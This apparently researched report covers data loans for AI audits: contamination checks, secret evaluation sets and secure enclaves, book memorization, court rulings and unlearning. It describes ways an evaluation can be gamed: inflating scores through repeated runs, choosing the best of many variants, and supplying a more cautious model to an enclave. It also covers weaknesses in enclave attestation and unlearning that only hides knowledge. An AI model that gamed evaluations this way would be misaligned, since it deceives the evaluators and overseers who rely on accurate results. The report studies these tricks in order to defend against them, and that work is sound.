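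Publishers may also accept a one-user limit on data more readily than an open-ended promise of security, because they already license e-books to libraries for one reader at a time. They also sell licenses with other limits. Information Today's *DPLA and Amazon Publishing to Provide Ebooks and Audiobooks to U.S. Libraries* describes a deal that covers more than 10,000 titles. A library can choose one reader at a time for two years, for example, or buy 40 loans with no expiry date and use up to ten at once. DPLA, the Digital Public Library of America, notes that the one-reader model creates queues and "friction" for popular books. The Palace Project's *How Palace is expanding digital book licensing models for libraries* lists more than 200,000 titles that a library can lend to five people at once.

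These licenses suggest that rights holders will negotiate the total number of loans, the number of simultaneous loans and the length of each loan separately. A package of 40 sessions, with up to ten at a time, would exactly cover the 20 auditors. Because libraries pay for these licenses, the licenses don't show what a custodian may do without permission.

### Limits that suit computation

The simplest control is to name each permitted user. When a researcher wanted to add a collaborator to a capsule with in-copyright books, the HathiTrust Research Center reviewed the new person too. Brundage and colleagues also mention dividing an audit so that different auditors assess different parts. One might check a corpus for test questions and another for personal data. Neither auditor could then leak everything, though neither would see a problem that involved both parts of the audit.

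Expiry dates and query rate limits make it harder to extract large amounts of text. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that OpenAI gave the evaluation group Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate. The same controls could apply to searches of a training corpus, although Apollo's access did not involve one.

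A query log lets the custodian check that the borrower is doing the agreed work. The queries also show what the auditor suspects, so the developer should not see the log during the audit.

A cap on displayed text has to apply to a whole document as well as to each search. Otherwise a borrower could read a book 50 words at a time. *Creating a Policy Framework for Analytic Access to In-Copyright Works* interprets the Google decision as requiring only that the original be "sufficiently difficult" to reconstruct, so the cap does not have to make copying impossible.

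Export limits work best when they cover content as well as size. The HathiTrust Research Center held back any set of results larger than 1 MB until it had spoken to the researcher. But 1 MB holds roughly 170,000 words of plain English text, more than most novels. The center's usage guide also barred files containing any text from the scans, although its general policy allowed short excerpts. A loan agreement should avoid this kind of contradiction by stating exactly what text, if any, the researcher may export.

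Computing quotas can unintentionally restrict an audit. A capsule user could have up to ten processors and about 20 GB of memory, while the study of Chinese corpora used a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory.

### A sample agreement for a contamination audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the 4,000 questions in a public test appear in a developer's 5 TB corpus. The developer keeps the files on its own machines, and an independent reviewer approves the auditor and checks the results.

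The auditor could use the method Li and colleagues developed for a test of wireless engineering mathematics. Their program splits each question into overlapping sequences of 13 words or symbols and stores them in an index. It then reads the corpus and counts the matches for each question. The index covers only the test, so it stays small however large the corpus is. Checking 4,027 problems against 12.9 billion sequences used about 6 GB of memory on one workstation. If 16 processes each read 10 MB a second, a 5 TB corpus would take about nine hours, so a three-day loan leaves time to repeat a failed run.

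The terms might be as follows, with illustrative limits:

1. **Request.** The auditor states the question, names the two people who will log in, and submits the program and a sample results file.
2. **Approval.** The reviewer checks identities and conflicts of interest within five working days. The developer may object only on grounds listed in the agreement, and an arbitrator decides any dispute within one day.
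3. **Method.** Before the session, both sides record the sequence length, the rule for calling a question contaminated and the cryptographic fingerprint of the corpus.
4. **Trial.** The auditor runs the program on public text, using the same kind of machine.
5. **Session.** The two named users have three days of access with no internet connection. Other auditors may work at the same time. The developer may not change the machine without the auditor's written approval, and any downtime extends the loan.
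6. **Reading.** The auditor may view up to 50 words around each of 200 matches, but no more than 500 words from any one document.
7. **Results.** The auditor may export question numbers, match counts and totals, in a file of up to 1 MB with no text from the corpus. The reviewer has two working days to approve it or cite the term it breaks.
8. **Closure.** The accounts expire, the auditor confirms in writing that they have kept only approved results, and deletion of the workspace begins. The reviewer keeps the logs for 90 days, and the auditor may publish the totals.

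The third term stops either side from choosing a method after seeing the results. Of the 800 questions that Li and colleagues set aside for testing models, 67% had a match when the sequences were eight words or symbols long, but under 4% did when they were 13 long. The published result should also state that the method misses reworded questions and does not check for leaked answers.

Several signs would suggest that the loan is going wrong:

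- **A control search fails.** The auditor should include some passages known to be in the corpus and some newly written ones. If the known passages do not match, either the program or the corpus copy is faulty. If many new passages match, the rule is too loose.
- **The searches drift away from the test.** Someone who requests consecutive passages from one novel may be copying it, and the reviewer should pause the session.
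- **The fingerprint changes.** The developer has altered the files, and the auditor cannot rely on results from before or after the change until the developer explains it.
- **The auditor keeps asking for more time.** The auditor may have planned badly, or the developer's machines may be failing. A record of downtime would help the reviewer tell which.
- **The reviewer rejects results without citing a term.** The auditor should take the dispute to the arbitrator before the accounts expire, while it is still possible to rerun the search.

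## Testing a model on an evaluation set that its developer never sees

A contamination audit looks for test questions that have already leaked, while an evaluator with an unpublished test wants to prevent the leak. Library rules offer little help with that because they were written for books, which stay just as useful to the next reader after each loan. A secret test can lose its value the first time a developer obtains the questions, and deleting the file afterward does not make them secret again.

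Because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's machines, evaluators mostly depend on the developer's promise not to log their questions or train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current external evaluation methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

### How leaked questions affect scores

Leaks of test data into training data are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a 2026 study in which contamination raised scores, and raised them more for bigger models and heavier contamination. These findings fit the searches of the training dataset DCLM-baseline, which found more than a quarter of the sampled MMLU questions.

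Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided, and 28% of the questions are in its training data. If it recalls the answer to every leaked question, it will score about 71%. The real effect would usually be smaller, because the training data may contain a question without its answer, and models do not memorize all of their training data. But someone who knows only the final score cannot tell how much of it came from recall.

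### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, built the FrontierMath test from unpublished mathematics problems, partly to avoid contamination. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

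Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. OpenAI promised not to train on the material, but Epoch called this promise a "verbal agreement" in a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

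Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, and kept 20 of its 48 private problems entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how one OpenAI model did on problems with different levels of secrecy:

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 52% |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | 42% |
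| 28 in Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 25% |
| 20 in Tier 4 | Neither | 55% |

Neither gap is statistically significant. In Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it had never received, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. An earlier model also did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. OpenAI's access therefore seems unlikely to explain its Tier 4 scores, although the withheld problems may be easier.

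The comparison for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring because the withheld set is small. With 53 withheld problems and 237 others, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point advantage, Epoch would need about 400 problems in each group, more than the whole test contains. An evaluator who plans to check for cheating this way should withhold a large number of problems, chosen at random.

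Withheld problems do not stay entirely secret once testing starts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received the text of all 48 problems. Only Epoch had the official solutions to 20 of them, but OpenAI could have kept the questions and worked out the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier round in which Epoch also tested Google's and xAI's models through their web apps, exposing the problems to two more companies.

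Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, since fewer people can check the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, mostly by correcting them. The revised test has 338 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to let someone run a program on another party's computer without that party seeing the data. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way across the internet, but a processor normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory.

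An enclave also protects the data during this step. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

The evaluator still has to know which program is running. As the enclave loads each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, it computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the code. Engineers call this measurement. The enclave then sends the hashes to the evaluator in a signed report, or attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

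σ = Sign(Hash(code), r)

where r is a random number that the evaluator has just chosen. The chip signs with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The evaluator uses the public key to check that σ came from a genuine chip and matches the expected code. Because r is new each time, nobody can reuse an old report from a machine that has since changed.

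An evaluator cannot tell from a hash alone what the program does. The software's developers also have to publish its source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can compile the code or rely on someone else to do it. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program.

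The evaluator also has to check that the published program is safe, because a chip would issue a valid attestation even for software that copied every test question to the developer. The enclave's operating system therefore has to disable the keyboard, screen and remote login, and its applications must be able to send data out only as both sides have agreed. The lowest layers of software belong to the chip manufacturer and are not open source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

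Cryptographers can hide the test questions without special hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted. Duddu and He put the time for language models at hundreds of seconds per token. At 100 seconds a token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from a hardware enclave at under 5%.

### Hiding code from the other party

In a secret test, two parties share the enclave and each wants to hide something from the other, so protection from the computer's owner is not enough. Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. The program would output who is richer, delete the balances and shut down.

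The millionaires can read the whole program before they use it, but an AI developer may want to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out sensitive passages. The enclave then checks that the hidden passages call only pre-approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so code built only from them should not be able to either.

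### The Gemini pilot

Google announced a trial of this method on August 27, 2026, in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. PySyft, software from another nonprofit, OpenMined, coordinated the test.

The procedure has seven steps:

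1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the test. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons.
2. **Launch.** One party starts and pays for the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privileges. The pilot used a computer on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, both with enclave features.
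3. **Attestation.** Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. **Rehearsal.** If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, either can supply a fake model or a fake test for the other to practice on.
5. **Upload.** Both parties send their files and code to the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. **Approval.** Each party reviews the visible parts of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
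7. **Result.** The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave, but in the pilot, AVERI received the model's full responses in encrypted form, decrypted them and had its own staff grade them. This did not expose the test because AVERI already had the prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Hiding the responses from Google matters because a model often repeats part of a question in its answer. Duddu and He warn that running a model in an enclave does not stop it from revealing its input this way.

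After AVERI's test, Singapore's AI safety institute ran a test with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues report no safety scores, number of prompts or running time for either test. The pilot therefore shows only that two organizations can complete the procedure with material they both want to protect. It does not show how safe Gemini is, or whether a model scores differently when its developer has had no chance to see the questions. Evaluators could study the second question by randomly splitting a new test, running half through the ordinary API for a year and the other half only in enclaves, and comparing later models' scores on the two halves.

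### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in which OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither the model nor the data needed protection. The job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

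The 2024 trial still had two advantages over the Gemini pilot. Both sides reviewed and signed all the evaluation code. The enclave also ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA services checked the attestation, so neither the evaluator nor the company providing the model controlled the machine.

According to Trask and colleagues, the human work of arranging legal agreements and reviewing code still delayed double-blind testing more than computing did in 2026. A standard contract and a standard set of approved software would help reduce these delays.

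### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not work together against the user. In the Gemini pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the very party that AVERI's prompts had to be hidden from. Trask and colleagues disclose three weaknesses that increased AVERI's dependence on Google:

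- The code that ran Gemini used some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because the build uses private signing keys.
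- Google's own service verified and signed the attestation report.

There is no sign that Google misused any of this, but the approved list was supposed to rule out hidden code that no outsider has inspected.

Google also had physical control of the servers. An enclave makes spying considerably harder, but someone with the machine and plenty of time might still break it. The report on the 2024 trial mentions past attacks that made secure chips malfunction or picked up information they leaked while working, and Duddu and He exclude such leaks from their security claims. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is too confident as a general rule.

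Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation and eight list OpenMined. The other seven belong to AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, which all took part. The paper describes the weaknesses openly but reports no attempt by an outside team to break the system.

The pilot probably protected AVERI well against accidents, because AVERI's prompts did not pass through Google's ordinary API, where a logging mistake could have put them in a future training set. It gave weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to obtain the prompts, although Google would have risked a scandal for the sake of some safety prompts. A test with more valuable secrets, such as one on cyberattacks for a government, would justify using a cloud company with no stake in the result. The developer would then have to let its encrypted weights run on another company's machines, possibly a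 competitor's.

Attestation also does not prove that the developer has supplied the right model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can certify that an output came from a particular program and input, but not that the input was the right one. A developer could load a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells. To make this harder, the evaluator could send a few hundred harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. The developer could also publish a hash of the weights it uses for customers, though outsiders would need some way to confirm that it used those weights.

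Some tests do not suit an enclave. Epoch lets models search the web during some FrontierMath runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint. If an enclave allowed web searches, the search terms could leak the questions. The largest models also need many machines, and the timing of messages between those machines might reveal information even if the messages are encrypted.

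Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could help test models with dangerous hacking skills, because the hash would stop matching if a model altered its surroundings. But they say the enclave measures software as it loads. Later changes could go unnoticed unless something kept checking.

Governments are interested in the method despite these problems. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research project between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

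### What a score gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, which contains some information about the test. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, from 0 to 1,000 correct, so one score reveals at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. That is a small fraction of the 1,000 bits in the answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. More detailed results reveal more. Separate scores for five subjects with 200 questions each can reveal up to 38 bits in total.

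Repeated testing can let a developer inflate its score without seeing a single question. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the developer submits 100 programs that guess at random, each always giving the same answer to the same question. They will all score close to 50%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program will score about 60% on those 1,000 questions, but still about 50% on new ones.

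A developer might test many versions of a model and announce the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one leading laboratory had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before publishing the top scorer. If 27 models each had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the top scorer on a 1,000-question test would get about 73% by chance.

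Statistics can put a limit on how misleading a score becomes. Assume the n test questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, and the developer chooses its final model after seeing k earlier scores, each of which could take m values. With 95% confidence, the final model's score on the test differs from its true score on the pool by no more than

√((k ln m + ln 40) / 2n)

The earlier scores could have come out in mᵏ different ways, and each might have led the developer to a different final model. The formula allows for all of them. For a test of 1,000 questions, it gives these limits in percentage points:

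| Earlier scores seen | Exact scores | Scores rounded to the nearest 10% | Pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

These are worst cases, and ordinary development would usually distort a score much less. But an evaluator should still count every run, including those the developer never publishes, because after ten exact scores, statistics alone can no longer rule out that a reported 80% is really 61%.

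### Making a secret test last

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of scored runs, just as a custodian might limit an auditor's sessions with a corpus. An evaluator could allow one run for each model the developer intends to release, plus one repeat if the machine fails. Someone outside the enclave has to count the runs, because a new enclave has no record of earlier sessions.

Coarser scores also help, as the table shows. A regulator may need to know only whether a model passed, in which case the evaluator can keep the exact score private. But if the pass mark is 70%, a developer whose model fails cannot tell whether it scored 69% or 30%, which makes the result much less useful for fixing the model.

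Computer scientists proposed a cleverer method in 2015, the reusable holdout. The evaluator gives the developer a practice set and keeps a secret set of similar questions. Each time the developer asks for a score, the evaluator's software runs the model on both sets. Suppose the software allows a gap of about 5 points between the two scores. If the model scores 82% on the practice set and 80% on the secret one, the developer receives only the practice score, which it could have calculated itself. If a later version scores 91% and 79%, the developer receives the secret score with a little random noise added, and learns that its improvement does not carry over to new questions.

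The secret set then becomes less reliable mainly when the developer overfits the practice set, so a careful developer can ask for many scores. Adding noise to every score is simpler but less effective. With this noise, the number of questions the evaluator needs for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores. A hundred times as many scores would require about ten times as many questions, compared with about a hundred times as many under the formula for exact scores.

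Eventually the evaluator has to write new questions. This is easy for simple arithmetic but hard for a test like FrontierMath, whose hardest problems can take a specialist days to solve. Replacing a quarter of the questions each year would spread out the work, and the evaluator could use the remaining questions to check that the new ones are about as difficult. The evaluator could publish the retired questions so that outsiders can look for errors and developers can see what their models got wrong.

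## Ending a loan and dealing with what a trained model keeps

A custodian that lends a restricted corpus usually wants it to stay private after the loan ends, unlike evaluators, who can publish old test questions once they no longer need them. The borrower should then keep only what the agreement allows. The custodian can arrange this fairly easily for a reader whose file expires or an auditor whose workspace it can wipe. It is harder with a developer, who can delete all the borrowed files and still have a model trained on them.

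### Evidence that a borrower has deleted the data

A library server's record that a digital loan has expired is good evidence that the official copy no longer works, but it doesn't show whether the reader made other copies by photographing the screen or breaking the DRM.

A custodian can do more to end a loan when the audit ran on its own machines, because it controls every disk the auditor used. It can encrypt the workspace and its backups with a key used for nothing else, then destroy the key when the loan ends, making any remaining files unreadable. A secure enclave likewise destroys its memory key when it shuts down. If the only copy of the workspace key was in dedicated hardware, a signed log of its destruction is better evidence than a statement that someone emptied a folder. The auditor still keeps the approved results and whatever they remember.

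If a developer received the files, nobody can prove that it deleted every copy, but the custodian could ask for a list of every system that held the data, deletion logs for each one and a signed statement from a named executive. A developer that trained on the custodian's machines never had the files, so the custodian only has to deal with the trained model.

### How much of a book stays in a model

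Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Their July 2026 version covers 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books from Books3. They chose 100 at random and picked the rest themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

Their program shows a model 50 tokens from a book and calculates the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. It then moves ten characters forward and repeats the test until it reaches the end. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

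p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p, the chance of reproducing the whole passage exactly, would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if p is at least 0.1%, or about one exact reproduction in 1,000 attempts. They then calculate how much of the book falls within such passages.

To check that the method was not picking up lucky guesses, the researchers ran it on Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole in-copyright books, and on Llama models using books published after the models' training. No passage reached the threshold except copyright notices and widely copied quotations.

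Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But the results varied enormously:

| Book | Model | Share of text memorized |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | 6% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | 4% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | Under 0.4% |

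*Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, was a poor example of what Llama could memorize. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A custodian that tested a random sample of passages could therefore miss a book that the model had memorized almost completely.

Cooper and colleagues also recovered a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its own output back to it, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

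The usual test can also understate memorization. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* instead of 50, the memorized share rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. But few people would type in long stretches of a novel to get the next few lines, and Sag argues in the OpenAI litigation that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. Current products may also behave differently, because the study used raw models without the filters that companies add to their chatbots, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

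A loan agreement could require the developer to let the custodian run this test before the model's release. The custodian would need access to the model's token probabilities. The study used 394 days of GPU time for just over 3,000 tests, or about three hours per book and model. Testing one model on 10,000 books at that rate would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, so a custodian would probably test the best-known titles and a random selection of the others. It should also test the model as it was before the loan, because the model may have learned a famous passage from another source.

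### Whether the weights are a copy

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a copy of a borrowed book, a developer that has deleted the files still has a copy after the due date. Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether weights contain copies, within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which represents German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and thought it did not matter exactly how memorization works. The court accepted that Germany's text-mining exception covers copying to prepare training data, but not the memorization that results from training, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

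The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It recognized that developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

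The same Munich court applied this reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes an AI song generator. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts to produce recognizable versions of six songs. Suno's software had broken the recordings into short segments and discarded some of the detail. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, the court compared this to MP3 and JPEG compression, which loses information but still produces a copy. The court granted GEMA an injunction, ordered Suno to disclose information about its use of the works, and declared that Suno owes damages. That judgment is not final either.

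In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the model's training before the trial ended, but continued to argue that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by offering the model there. Judge Joanna Smith (2025) rejected that argument on November 4. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

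The two courts disagree less than they appear to, because they had different evidence. GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy simply because training had involved copying, and did not claim that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. An English court could still decide that a model holding nearly all of *Harry Potter* contains a copy of it.

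Getty's appeal may clarify the question. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a further ruling on December 16, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She said that no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and that reasonable lawyers could differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

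The EU's Court of Justice could address training in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, but it may not. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses the trained model separately from the copying that precedes it. Yet Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence Google trained on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of them. The judges do not have to follow his advice.

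American courts have not settled whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it was trained on. Taylor Wessing points out that in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria considered memorization only as a possible source of market harm, not as evidence that the weights were a copy. Cooper and colleagues think that some models could be derivative works of some books, though fair use might still protect them. A developer that sells or publishes its weights would have a weaker defense than one that keeps them on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights also receives the memorized text.

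While these appeals are pending, a custodian can write its loan agreement so that any model that reproduces more than a stated amount of a borrowed work counts as retained material, regardless of the model's status under copyright law. The agreement would bind the borrower, but not someone who later obtained the model from the borrower.

### Deleting the model

The most complete remedy is to delete the model, and US regulators have sometimes required this. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the pictures it had kept improperly and any models it had developed with them, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data the company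 had collected from children.

These orders show that a regulator can require a company to give up a model along with the data. But they involved relatively small systems, and no regulator or court appears to have ordered a leading developer to delete a large language model. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained. US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, so Cooper and colleagues think a court could order a developer to destroy a model if it ruled that the model was an infringing copy.

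Deleting the model would often be out of proportion to the loan. If a library had supplied 1% of a model's training text, the developer would also lose what the model had learned from the other 99%. Few developers would agree to that as the normal end of a loan, though they might accept it as a penalty for a serious breach.

Deletion also does not work once the weights are public. Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, and Meta cannot erase those copies. A custodian that wants to be able to require deletion has to prohibit public release. Its terms should also cover models that the developer trains on the original model's outputs, since these may retain some of what the original learned.

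### Retraining without the borrowed data

Retraining from scratch without the borrowed books removes their influence, but the developer has to pay for the whole training run again. A developer could reduce this cost by saving a copy of the model just before introducing the borrowed books. If the books appear only in the last 5% of training, the developer can go back to that copy and repeat only that 5%, plus any later work to turn the model into a chatbot.

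In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. With 20 equal parts, withdrawing one book means retraining one model on 5% of the data. The method suits simple classifiers better than language models, which usually need a lot of varied text to be useful.

With either approach, the custodian needs evidence that the developer left out the books, such as a training log and a fingerprint of the new corpus. Running Cooper and colleagues' test on the new model would also help, but failing to extract a book does not prove that the model never trained on it.

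### Unlearning methods and hidden knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. One simple method reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. The developer also trains the model on other material to preserve its general abilities.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft reported an early attempt to make a trained model forget specific books. They trained Llama 2 7B to produce generic continuations in place of what it had learned from the Harry Potter books, which took about one hour of GPU time. Afterward, the model's scores on general tests hardly changed, and it could no longer answer many questions about Harry Potter, though it may still have contained the answers.

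In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether information remained in models after unlearning. They applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which could not be worked out from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

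Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered unlearned information without further training by using quantization, a common technique that stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. Models that had undergone unlearning while preserving their general abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before quantization and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight.

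A later method came closer to removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning to teach a partly scrambled copy of itself. The second model mostly did not learn the knowledge that the first no longer displayed. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the second model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data, but still needed 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining. The experiments did not test removing a library of books from a commercial model.

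A custodian should therefore not accept a developer's word that a model has unlearned a book. It could adapt Deeb and Roger's test by retraining the model on half of the book's passages and checking whether it can produce the rest. The custodian would also have to give the same retraining to a model that never saw the book, to measure how much can be guessed from those passages. It should also repeat the test on a quantized copy of the developer's model. If either version produces more of the remaining passages than the comparison model does, the developer's model still retains the text, though the developer may have made it harder for customers to obtain.

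### Training modules that an owner can withdraw

Developers can also design a model so that borrowed data affects only one part of it. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, uses a mixture of experts. This is a model with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. The process works as follows:

1. The developer trains a base model on public data and gives a copy to each data owner.
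2. Each owner trains a new expert on its own data and computers. The public expert stays fixed, so that all the new experts learn to work with it.
3. The developer combines the experts without needing to see the private data or train them together.
4. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's expert, and the rest of the model keeps working.

The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at a time, on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' experts raised the public model's average score by 41% in relative terms, which would take a score of 40 to about 56. The combined model also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1% on average, and it outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data at once using the same amount of computing.

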